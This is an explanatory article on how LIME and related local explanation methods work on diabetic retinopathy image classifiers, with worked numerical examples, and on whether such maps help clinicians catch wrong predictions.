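# LIME and other local explanations for diabetic retinopathy classifiers, and whether they help clinicians catch wrong or manipulated predictions

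## Retinal screening, its classifiers and the errors to be caught

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Screening programmes look for it in colour photographs of the back of the eye, called fundus photographs. Some places now grade these photographs with an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category. Researchers often pair the category with a heatmap, an overlay that colours regions of the picture by their estimated influence on the result. One way to make the heatmap is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which hides parts of the photograph and records how the prediction changes.

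Suppose a classifier labels a retinal photograph "referable", meaning that the patient should see an ophthalmologist. A coloured map appears beside the photograph, with a red patch near the centre of the retina. The clinician must decide whether to believe the label. The map is useful if it improves that decision, especially if it helps the clinician reject a wrong label.

### The disease and its grades

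About 103 million adults had diabetic retinopathy (DR) in 2020, and the number is projected to reach 160 million by 2045, according to *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara, 2026). Most people with DR notice nothing until the disease is advanced, so programmes have to screen people who feel well.

The earliest visible sign of diabetic retinopathy is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in the wall of a capillary that shows up as a red dot. It is rarely wider than 0.125 mm, while the optic disc (the pale circle where the nerve leaves the eye) is about 1.5 mm wide. Haemorrhages are leaks of blood. The smallest look almost the same as microaneurysms, but larger blots and streaks can cover a fair part of a disc's width. Hard exudates are yellow, sharp-edged deposits of fat and protein from leaking vessels, and range from specks to broad patches.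 Soft exudates, or cotton wool spots, are pale, blurred patches where nerve fibres have swollen for lack of blood. They are often a quarter of a disc wide or more. In the last stage, very fine new vessels grow. They bleed easily, and a tangle of them can spread wider than the disc.

Clinicians grade these signs on the international clinical scale. Grade 0 is no DR. Grade 1 (mild) means microaneurysms only. Grades 2 (moderate) and 3 (severe) add haemorrhages, exudates and beaded veins, in growing number. Grade 4 (proliferative) means new vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* notes that clinical trials tend to use a finer, 15-step scale. In screening, the decision that matters is whether the DR is referable, meaning grade 2 or worse. Oladele and colleagues also count any swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina, as referable.

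The referral threshold sits next to the grade that is hardest to see. A standard photograph covers about 45 degrees of the eye, or roughly 13 millimetres of retina. When the photograph is shrunk to 512 pixels across, a common size for research models, the largest microaneurysm is about five pixels wide and fills around one ten-thousandth of the picture.

### From photograph to prediction

A classifier receives a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels as a block of 786,432 numbers. Most retinal classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over that block. The early filters respond to edges and spots, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The final layer produces one score for each grade, z₀ to z₄, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If the five probabilities are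 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05, the probability of referable DR is the sum of the last three, 0.65. The software compares this sum with a threshold its developers set in advance. Some classifiers skip the grades and produce the referable probability directly.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters until the probabilities match the grades that human readers gave to thousands of photographs. Nobody programs the network with a definition of a haemorrhage or a rule that the grade should depend on one.

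Two numbers describe how well the result works. Sensitivity is the share of people with referable disease whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the classifier leaves alone. A lower threshold raises the first and reduces the second. For a real case, take iPredict-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared on 2 July 2026. In the trial that the FDA (2026) summarised, the software flagged 184 of 215 people with more than mild DR, a sensitivity of 85.6%, and correctly passed 602 of 656 others, a specificity of 91.8%. (The 215 include people whose reference photographs the expert graders could not grade.)

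The chance that a "referable" mark is right depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the software's sensitivity and specificity. In the trial, the software flagged 238 people and was correct for 184 of them, or 77%, but a quarter of the participants had the disease. Where only 5% have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make a mark right only about 35% of the time.

### Autonomous screening and assisted reading

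An explanation map can only help if somebody qualified looks at it, and in much of automated retinal screening nobody does. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" software interprets the images without a physician's review at the point of care. With iPredict-DR, a clinician or assistant with at most half an hour of training takes two photographs of each eye and uploads them. The software returns a report that says either that more than mild DR was detected or that it was not, or a notice that the images are too poor to use. The person who receives the report may never have graded a retina. After a false alarm, the patient visits a specialist, who finds nothing. A missed case is worse, because the patient goes home and no eye specialist looks at the photographs. In the trial, this happened to 31 of the 215 people.

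Four products are authorised for this kind of use in the United States. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's records, lists eight decisions: three for IDx-DR (the first in April 2018), two for EyeArt, two for AEYE-DS and one for iPredict-DR. IDx-DR is now sold as LumineticsCore. The European market has more products. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* (Grzybowski and Jin, 2026) counted 13 certified systems for autonomous or semi-autonomous detection as of 23 October 2025.

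Britain has held back from automated grading, although Scotland has used a simpler, rules-based grader since 2011. In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend automated grading, and it opened a consultation that ran until 3 August (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye screening programme*, 2026). Under the human system, a first grader reads every set of photographs, a second reads those that show damage or are hard to read, and a third settles disagreements. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), tested several products in the English programme and proposed them as a filter ahead of the human graders. In this hybrid system, humans would read only the photographs the software passes on and would not check those it clears.

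In assisted reading, the other arrangement, the software makes a suggestion and a clinician decides. The Canadian company DIAGNOS (2026) describes its CARA System this way, with the optometrist "in full control of every clinical decision". It holds licences in Canada and Saudi Arabia, and in September 2026 the company was still asking the FDA how the agency would classify the product. Explanations can help a clinician catch errors only in assisted reading. In autonomous screening, an explanation map may still help engineers audit the software, but it does not protect patients at the time of screening.

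### Where wrong outputs come from

Some retinal photographs are hard to grade, even for ophthalmologists. Rahimy, Karth and Peng (2018), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared the majority vote of ophthalmologists with the grade that retinal specialists agreed on, and found 193 disagreements. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of them, image artifacts for 20% and misclassified haemorrhages for 16%. Classifiers learn from human grades, so lesions that graders tend to miss can also be missing from the training labels. When the team gave its algorithm higher-resolution images and tuned it on a small set of agreed grades, the algorithm's area under the curve for moderate or worse DR (1.0 is perfect separation of sick from healthy, 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.934 to 0.986.

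Retaking a photograph can change the classifier's result. In a repeatability test that the FDA summary reports for iPredict-DR, the same operator photographed the same eyes twice, and the two results agreed 94.7% of the time. A lesion may also lie outside the frame, where no explanation map of the photograph can show it. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A panoramic perspective* that standard photographs cover only the central 30 to 50 degrees, although lesions further out predict faster progression.

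Errors also appear when the software moves to a new camera or new patients. The FDA cleared iPredict-DR for one camera, the DRSPlus, and IDx-DR for a different one, but clinics do not always have the right camera. In Oslo, for example, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI Grading* had to crop ultra-widefield photographs to resemble the 45-degree images that EyeArt expects. The UK National Screening Committee's review found that accuracy differed by manufacturer and by place, and that some products may perform differently by ethnicity or age. In *Simulating Clinical AI Assistance using Multimodal LLMs*, Barakat and Lotter (2025) ran an open medical model, MedGemma, on two public collections. Its specificity was 0.76 on photographs from France and 0.41 on photographs from a clinic in India, with sensitivity above 0.9 on both. Part of that gap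 may come from the labels, since three specialists settled the French grades and a single specialist gave each Indian grade.

A classifier can also make correct predictions by relying on a feature unrelated to the disease, and then fail where the two no longer occur together. Suppose, as an invented example, that most of the severe cases in a training set came from one hospital, whose camera leaves a small notch at the edge of every frame. The notch predicts severe disease in that set and is far easier to detect than a microaneurysm, so the classifier may well learn to rely on it. It would then score well on test photographs from the same hospital but flag healthy eyes at other sites that use the same camera. Nothing in the training procedure rules this out.

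The last source of error is deliberate manipulation. An adversarial image has been altered, usually too faintly for a human to notice, to make the classifier give a wrong output, such as grade 0 for a photograph full of haemorrhages.

Of these errors, a map is most likely to expose reliance on the notch, because any clinician can recognise that a bright patch on the edge of the frame is absurd. The map cannot highlight a microaneurysm that had no effect on the prediction. After a change of camera, the map may highlight real lesions even though the predicted probability is wrong.

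### What would count as help

A heatmap of this kind is a local explanation, meaning that it accounts for one prediction on one photograph, not for the classifier's behaviour in general. Its faithfulness is how well it matches what the classifier relied on, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a clinician. An explanation can easily have one without the other. In the notch example, a map that coloured the haemorrhages would be plausible but false, and would encourage the clinician to trust a broken classifier. A map that coloured the notch would look ridiculous but would be more useful, because it would show the fault. Oladele and colleagues found that eye-disease researchers often judge explanations by their plausibility without checking that they are faithful.

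A clinician makes a correct override by rejecting a wrong prediction and a wrong override by rejecting a right one. Overreliance is accepting a wrong prediction that the clinician would have avoided without the system, so measuring it requires some record of how the clinician reads alone. Barakat and Lotter produced something like overreliance using language models in place of clinicians. They told GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, that another AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and then supplied only wrong predictions. GPT-4o's ability to separate referable from non-referable photographs fell to chance, while MedGemma's fell much less when it was given the same wrong predictions. Barakat and Lotter say that the pattern still needs checking in people.

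Comparing clinicians' accuracy with and without the map can lead to exactly the wrong conclusion about whether it helps them catch errors. Suppose a classifier correctly marks 900 of 1,000 photographs as referable or non-referable, close to iPredict-DR's rate in its trial. The clinician can only accept or reject each mark, and the figures for the clinician are invented.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with map |
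|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 900) | 800 | 880 |
| Wrong overrides (of 900) | 100 | 20 |
| Correct overrides (of 100) | 50 | 30 |
| Final decisions that are right (of 1,000) | 850 | 910 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 91%, but the clinician now catches only 30 of the classifier's 100 errors, down from 50. The map only made people agree with the software more often, which raises accuracy when the software is usually right. If a is the classifier's accuracy, w the share of its correct predictions that the clinician overrides, and c the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, the final accuracy is a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c. When a is 0.9, a one-point fall in w raises final accuracy nine times as much as a one-point rise in c.

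To isolate the map's effect, a study also has to give two groups of clinicians the same predictions, show the map to only one group, and count overrides of right and wrong predictions separately. If it instead compares clinicians working alone with clinicians who have both a prediction and a map, any gain may come entirely from the prediction. The study needs many photographs, because this classifier makes only about ten errors in every 100.

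## How a LIME explanation of a retinal photograph is built

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier's predictions without looking inside it. LIME is a perturbation-based method, which means it alters the input and records the output. It hides different parts of the photograph in many copies and records the probabilities that the classifier returns for them. It then fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to those probabilities so that it imitates the classifier on images similar to this photograph. The surrogate gives each patch of the photograph a weight, and the explanation map colours the patches with the largest weights. The person making the map has many settings to choose.

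To show what LIME could catch, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME maps of the same pictures, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of that change may have come from seeing the pictures twice, since no group saw them again without the maps. Still, LIME exposed the same problem as the notch in the previous section.

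Many signs of DR are tiny, though, whereas snow covers a large part of a picture. Their small size causes problems at nearly every step of building the explanation.

### Cutting the photograph into patches

LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels that it will hide or show as units. It hides patches rather than single pixels because a 512 by 512 photograph has 262,144 pixels, and hiding one rarely changes a prediction.

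LIME's default tool for dividing the photograph into patches is quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position. It has no setting for the number of patches. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), a mathematical analysis of the image version of LIME, reports that quickshift produced about 60 patches on average on a set of everyday photographs. Among the alternatives, SLIC accepts a rough target for the number of patches, and Felzenszwalb's method has a scale setting that controls the number indirectly. Another option is a grid of squares, which ignores the content of the picture.

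Suppose LIME divides the 512 by 512 pixel photograph into 100 equal patches. Each has about 2,621 pixels, so it is roughly 51 pixels across. On a standard photograph that is about 1.3 mm of retina, nearly the width of the optic disc. A microaneurysm of 5 by 5 pixels fills about 1% of its patch. If LIME colours the patch, the rest of the coloured area may include part of a blood vessel, and the clinician cannot tell from the map whether the microaneurysm or the vessel moved the prediction.

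Making the patches as small as the microaneurysm would take about 10,500 of them, and the surrogate would have to estimate a weight for each. Small patches also work poorly for large lesions. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019) divided 96-pixel-wide microscope images of lymph nodes into square grids. The finest grid, 576 squares of 4 by 4 pixels, produced a practically blank map because no single square held enough of the tumour to affect the prediction.

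Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas show why this happens. If a detector responds only when a whole shape is visible, and the shape lies in one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. If the shape straddles two patches, each gets about a half, because hiding either one breaks the shape. With four patches, each gets about an eighth, so even their total drops by half. These values assume that LIME counts all the altered images about equally. A retinal classifier may recognise half a haemorrhage, but splitting a lesion across patches probably still lowers their weights. Small patches would suit microaneurysms and dilute the large haemorrhages, while large patches would do the opposite. No single patch count suits a disease whose signs range from five pixels to more than the width of the optic disc.

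The segmentation method also affects the explanation. In the lymph-node study, the team adjusted quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method to produce equal numbers of patches. The most important regions overlapped in most of the images the team examined, but the weights differed, and SLIC tended to give the lowest. Felzenszwalb's method sometimes merged all the similar-looking tissue into one very large patch with a weight above 0.95. The same could happen in retinal photographs, because much of a healthy retina is an even orange. A clinician would learn very little from a patch covering a third of the eye.

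People often choose the segmentation method and the number of patches by eye. In a later study of chest scans, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2021) chose SLIC with about 15 patches because it separated the lungs from the background well. Checking that the patches follow the anatomy is sensible, but their lymph-node paper treats the best settings as those that give the most interpretable explanations, which is a bad rule. Anyone who adjusts the settings until the map looks right is selecting for plausibility, and the map may be no more faithful than before. As an alternative, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues ran LIME on several square grids of different sizes and added up the maps, which is better in this respect because it leaves much less to adjust.

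### Masks and fills

The software next makes a set of altered photographs. For each one, it generates a mask, which is a list with a 1 for every patch that stays visible and a 0 for every patch that it hides.

In their paper, Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of visible patches at random, so some masks hide almost nothing and others almost everything. The software instead hides each patch with a probability of one half, so with 100 patches it nearly always hides between 35 and 65. In practice, the classifier therefore receives many photographs with about half of the retina blanked out. Its training data probably included nothing like them, and its output on them may be erratic.

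LIME has to fill the hidden patches with something. The original paper used grey, which is also the default in the version for the R programming language documented by tidymodels, a collection of R packages. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues used black in the lymph-node study. The original software defaults to the average colour of each patch.

Black is a poor fill colour for hidden patches in retinal photographs because haemorrhages are also dark, and a classifier may respond to a black patch as if it were a bleed. Hiding a healthy patch would then raise the predicted probability of referable DR, so LIME would give that patch a negative weight. Hiding a real haemorrhage would replace one dark area with another, so its weight could be close to zero. The classifier may similarly mistake a pale fill for cotton wool spots.

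Filling a hidden patch with its average colour works well for the smallest lesions. If a microaneurysm is 60 levels darker than its surroundings, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and takes up 1% of the patch, it lowers the patch's average by only 0.6 of a level. The filled patch looks like plain retina, with the microaneurysm and any vessels gone. The method can fail for a large haemorrhage, which may well get a patch of its own because it has a distinct colour and a clear edge. The average colour of that patch is dark red, so the "hidden" haemorrhage is still a dark red blot of the same shape. The classifier's output may hardly change, in which case LIME would give almost no weight to the most obvious lesion in the eye.

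For a linear classifier, one that just multiplies each pixel by a coefficient and adds up the results, Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the effect of the fill exactly. The weight of patch j is

wⱼ = Σ λᵤ (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ), summed over the pixels u in the patch,

where λᵤ is the classifier's coefficient for pixel u, xᵤ is the pixel's original value and x̄ᵤ is its value after filling. If a patch is identical to its fill, the weight is zero however large the coefficients are. They confirmed this on a picture of a handwritten digit with a black fill, where a black patch got a weight of zero although the classifier had high coefficients there. Retinal photographs usually have a black border around the round image of the eye. With a black fill, LIME can never give that border any weight. And if the camera's notch from the earlier example is itself black, LIME would miss it.

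Some features are spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", whose predictions LIME cannot explain by hiding patches. Similarly, a retinal classifier might recognise a hospital's camera by a slight tint or blur across the whole photograph. Filling the hidden patches with an average colour even preserves the tint. LIME could therefore miss the kind of shortcut that fails when the software is used with another camera.

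### Which grade to explain

The classifier then grades every altered photograph and returns five probabilities for each, one per grade. LIME explains one probability at a time, so someone has to choose whether to explain the probability of the predicted grade, of another grade, or of referable DR.

These choices can give very different maps of the same prediction. For example, a patch with a large haemorrhage might push the classifier from moderate towards severe, with weights of −0.01, −0.02, −0.12, +0.13 and +0.02 for grades 0 to 4. (The weights add up to zero because the five probabilities always add up to one.) If the classifier's final answer is "moderate" and LIME explains that grade, the haemorrhage counts as evidence against the label, with a weight of −0.12. A map that shows only supporting patches would leave it out. A clinician might then reasonably conclude that the classifier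 had missed the haemorrhage, even though the haemorrhage strongly affected the probabilities.

For referable DR (grades 2 to 4), the same patch has a weight of −0.12 + 0.13 + 0.02 = +0.03. LIME weights can be added because, as Garreau and Mardaoui show, they are linear in the classifier's output. The explanation of a sum is therefore the sum of the explanations, apart from sampling noise and a small effect of the fitting method. Screening decides whether to refer a patient, so the referable probability is usually the right one to explain, and the map's label should name that probability.

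Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain several classes that Google's Inception network predicted for one picture. The network's top prediction for a picture of an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. The LIME map for that class highlighted the fretboard. They argued that such a map increases trust in the classifier even though the answer is wrong, because it shows the classifier behaving reasonably. That may be fair for an engineer judging the network as a whole. For a clinician deciding about one patient, however, a reasonable-looking map is especially dangerous when the label is wrong, because it could lead the clinician to trust that label.

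### Fitting the surrogate

LIME now has a table with one row per altered photograph, listing which patches were visible and what probability came back. It looks for the simple model that best reproduces the table. Ribeiro and colleagues write this as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here x is the original photograph and f is the classifier's probability for the chosen grade. G is a family of simple models, g is one member of it, and ξ(x) is the member that LIME returns as the explanation. L measures how badly g approximates f, Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and πₓ sets how much each altered photograph counts. "Argmin" means the g that makes the total as small as possible.

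For images, g is linear: g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …, where z′ is the mask, z′ⱼ is its entry for patch j, and wⱼ is that patch's weight. (The paper's formula leaves out the constant w₀, but the software includes it.) The error is a weighted sum of squares,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

over all the altered photographs z, where z′ is the mask that produced z. The importance of each one follows an exponential kernel,

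πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance between the original and the altered photograph, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly importance falls as the distance grows. An unaltered photograph counts fully, with πₓ = 1.

In the paper, Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K patches and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K patches exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a regression that forces weak weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the chosen patches by least squares. K was 10 for the guitar picture. With the same limit, a surrogate for an eye with 30 haemorrhages in separate patches would drop at least 20 of them. The software instead defaults to ridge regression, which adds λ Σ wⱼ² to the error, with λ = 1. This pulls every weight slightly towards zero but keeps them all.

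### Three patches worked by hand

Suppose a photograph has three patches, A, B and C. A and B each contain a haemorrhage, and C contains none. The classifier returns 0.9 if at least one haemorrhage is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. Three patches allow eight masks. For now, all eight have equal weight, and the fit has no ridge penalty.

When the set of masks is complete and equally weighted, a patch's weight is the average output when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. When A is visible, the output is always 0.9. When A is hidden, the output is 0.9 in the two masks that show B and 0.1 in the two that do not, which averages 0.5. A's weight is therefore 0.4, and B's is the same by symmetry. For C, both averages are 0.7, so its weight is 0. The intercept w₀ is 0.3.

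| Visible haemorrhages | Number of masks | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| A only | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B only | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The surrogate is off by 0.2 every time, and its squared errors add up to 0.32. The squared differences between the classifier's outputs and their average add up to 0.96. R², the share of the variation that the surrogate accounts for, is therefore 1 − 0.32/0.96 = 2/3.

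This explanation is good in some ways, because it gives weight to both haemorrhages and none to the empty patch. But the surrogate gives the full photograph a probability of 1.1, which is impossible. The surrogate is linear, so it can only add contributions together, while the classifier's output is the same with one haemorrhage as with two.

This error can mislead a clinician who acts on the weights. The notes that come with the LIME software recommend reading a weight as the amount by which the probability would fall if that feature were removed. Suppose a clinician decides that the dark spot in patch A is dust on the lens. Under the recommended reading, the probability without A is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the referral looks doubtful. But the classifier would still return 0.9 because of patch B. The reading gives the correct probability, 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, when both patches are removed. With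 a real photograph, the clinician can only find out whether the reading is correct by hiding the patch and running the classifier again.

### How close is "local"?

So far all eight masks have counted equally. LIME is "local" because its kernel gives more weight to masks that leave most of the photograph visible.

The original paper suggests using straight-line (L2) distance between images. The software instead uses the cosine distance between masks, which here equals 1 − √v, where v is the visible share of the patches. Its kernel is exp(−D²/2ν²), with a default width ν of 0.25, which is the paper's formula with σ² = 2ν². In the three-patch example, the full photograph has an importance of 1, compared with 0.76 when one patch is hidden, 0.24 when two are hidden, and 0.0003 when all three are hidden. Refitting the surrogate with these values gives the second row below, and a narrower kernel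 gives the third.

| Kernel | Weight of A and of B | Weight of C | Surrogate's value for the full photograph | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All masks equal | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Width 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Width 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

All three rows use the same classifier and photograph. The weights of A and B shrink because a narrow kernel emphasises the masks that hide only one haemorrhage, and hiding one alone makes no difference. The masks that hide both reveal the effect, but they are further from the original and count for less. With a narrow enough kernel, LIME assigns no importance to any patch. This accurately describes the effect of small changes to the photograph, but a blank map over an eye with two haemorrhages would baffle a clinician. The situation is not rare, because an eye with advanced disease has many lesions, any few of which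 might be enough for a referral.

R² is also a poor guide here, because it falls to zero while the surrogate's value for the actual photograph improves from 1.10 to 0.96 to the correct value of 0.90.

With a realistic number of patches, the default kernel has much less effect than this example suggests. Tossing a coin for each of 100 patches hides about 40 to 60 of them in most masks, and the importance of those masks ranges only from 0.67 down to 0.34. No mask is close to the original photograph, so the kernel has little to emphasise. If 98 empty patches joined A and B, the weights of the two haemorrhages would be about 0.39, almost the same as with no kernel. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, for wide kernels, a patch's weight is twice the difference between the average output when the patch is visible and the average over all masks. In the example that is 2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4. So on a 100-patch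 retinal photograph, the default software roughly measures how much a patch matters when half of the other patches are hidden, rather than the effect of small changes to the original. Measuring small changes requires masks that hide only a few patches, which the paper's own sampling scheme sometimes produces.

The cosine distance also doesn't depend on where the hidden patches are, so hiding a patch over the macula counts as much as hiding one in a corner of the frame.

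Kernel widths from different packages are not comparable. The implementation documented by DEEL-AI uses Euclidean distance and a default width of 45, and it generates 150 altered images where the original software generates 1,000. A retinal study that reports only that its maps came from LIME omits most of the details needed to reproduce them.

### How many samples, and how long they take

A photograph divided into 100 patches can be masked in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways, but the software tries only 1,000 of them by default. The weights therefore contain sampling noise, and two runs on the same photograph can give different maps.

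In the example with two haemorrhages and 98 empty patches, the surrogate misses the classifier's output by about 0.2 on each altered photograph. With n altered photographs, the typical random error in a weight is about 2 × 0.2/√n, or 0.013 for the default of 1,000. The haemorrhages' weights, at 0.39, are far larger than this error. The empty patches have true weights of zero, but the largest of their 98 estimated weights will probably be about 0.03, so a reader could not pick out a microaneurysm with a true weight of 0.02.

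Using more samples makes the weights more consistent between runs, but the improvement is slow. In the lymph-node study, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues repeated explanations of the same image until the weights agreed, and settled on 10,000 samples. Repeated runs then differed by 0.001 or less on average, while the most important patches had weights between 0.5 and 0.9. Their images mostly had 20 to 40 patches, so a retinal photograph cut more finely would probably need more samples. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights eventually stabilize, but the number of samples their theorem requires grows with the seventh power of the number of patches, so going from 50 patches to 100 multiplies it by 128. This is a worst-case guarantee, and they acknowledge that it is loose.

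At the other extreme, 150 samples for 100 patches would give the regression hardly more observations than unknowns. With 10,500 microaneurysm-sized patches, the regression would need more than 10,000 samples just to determine the weights without the ridge penalty.

Each sample requires one run of the classifier, so computing time is the number of samples multiplied by the time for one prediction. Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) compared LIME with four other kinds of map on skin-cancer images in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, and note that LIME may be slower than other methods for this reason. In 2016, one explanation of an Inception prediction took about ten minutes, though hardware has improved since then. Assuming a classifier processes 200 photographs a second, 1,000 samples take 5 seconds and 10,000 take 50. Either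 is acceptable for a single doubtful patient, but a programme with 1,000 photographs a day would need about 14 hours of computing at 10,000 samples each. Explaining additional grades adds almost no computing time, because each run already returns all five probabilities.

### From weights to a coloured map

Finally, the software turns the weights into a picture. The usual display highlights the five patches with the largest positive weights. It can also show patches with negative weights in another colour.

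The choice of five patches is arbitrary. In the photograph with two haemorrhages and 98 empty patches, the top five will be the two haemorrhages plus the three patches of healthy retina that happened to get the highest weights from random noise. If the display only outlines the patches, all five look equally important, and a clinician can't tell from the picture that three are there by chance. The clinician may waste time searching healthy retina for a lesion, or decide that the classifier is unreliable and override a correct referral.

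A heatmap that colours every patch according to its weight avoids this, but the colour scale then matters. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues used a fixed scale from −1 to 1 for most of their maps. On one image the weights were so small that the map was almost white, although the classifier's confidence in its answer was above 98%. They redrew it with a series of narrower scales, the narrowest running from −0.001 to 0.001, and suggested that a pathologist could do the same. Narrowing the scale can bring out a faint pattern, but it also makes weights of 0.001 as vivid as weights of 0.8. Software that stretches each map to its own maximum does this without notifying the user. A fixed scale, printed beside the map, is safer for retinal work.

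Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how faithful the surrogate is. The LIME software stores the fit score and the surrogate's prediction along with the weights, but the highlighted picture shows neither. In the three-patch example, a reader who saw the surrogate's value of 1.1 beside the classifier's output of 0.9 would at least have had reason not to do arithmetic with the weights.

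Missed disease is the hardest case to display. If the classifier fails to detect either haemorrhage and returns 0.1 for all eight masks, every weight is zero and the map is blank, just as it would be for a healthy eye. Similarly, in the lymph-node maps, the weights were tiny whenever the classifier's output was "no tumour", whether that was right or wrong. Those classifiers seem to have learned to detect signs of tumour and to output "no tumour" when they found none. A DR classifier may well work the same way, in which case the map would not help a clinician reviewing a false "no DR" result to find the lesion.

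## Other ways to explain a single prediction

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 methods, including LIME, that remove parts of a model's input to measure their influence. These methods differ in how they remove a part, which output they explain, and how they turn the results into a score. Occlusion, Shapley values and RISE can hide the same patches of a retinal photograph as LIME and explain the same probability, but they give different scores because they summarise the classifier's outputs differently.

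Some methods explain a prediction without hiding patches. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients use the network's internal workings, and a counterfactual image shows how the photograph would have to change to get a different grade.

### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one area of the photograph, runs the classifier again and records how far the output falls. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across everyday pictures. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". A retinal team could similarly record which grade the classifier gives at each position of the square.

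Occlusion uses no surrogate and no random masks, so two runs on the same photograph give the same map. Each position of the covering square takes one run of the classifier. To compare occlusion with other methods, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time over 224-pixel pictures, which makes 441 positions. That square is far too big to isolate a microaneurysm. A 16-pixel square moved in the same steps over a 512-pixel photograph would have 3,969 positions and take about 20 seconds at 200 photographs a second.

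Occlusion could work well for an eye with a single tiny lesion. If one microaneurysm adds 0.02 to the probability, covering it lowers the probability by that much, whereas LIME's sampling noise could easily hide an effect that small. However, a grey square with sharp edges doesn't look like anything in a retina, so the classifier may react to the square itself, wherever it is placed.

Hiding one patch at a time works less well when an eye has several lesions. In the three-patch example from the previous section, the classifier returns 0.9 as long as the haemorrhage in A or the one in B is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding only A or only B leaves the output at 0.9 because the other haemorrhage is still visible. Hiding C, which is empty, also changes nothing. All three patches therefore score 0, and the map is blank even though the eye has two haemorrhages.

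Hiding patches in pairs would reveal the problem, since the output falls by 0.8 when A and B are both hidden. But 100 patches make 4,950 pairs, and if the eye has three such haemorrhages, the team would have to try 161,700 triples.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. For a photograph, the players are the patches, and the payoff is the difference between the classifier's output for the full photograph and its output with every patch hidden. The method starts with all patches hidden and reveals them one at a time, crediting each patch with the resulting change in output. It then averages each patch's credit over all possible orders.

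Three patches can be revealed in six orders. In three of them, A comes before B, and revealing A raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other three, B has already raised the output, so A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore (3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0)/6 = 0.4. B's is also 0.4, and C's is 0.

For M patches, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S of patches that leaves out patch j. Here |S| is the number of patches in S, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only those patches are visible. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in S come before j.

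In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with three properties. The values and the model's output with nothing visible add up to its output for the full input. A feature that is absent from the input gets no credit. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's Shapley value doesn't fall. In the example, 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives the correct 0.9, whereas LIME's surrogate with equally weighted masks gave an impossible 1.1.

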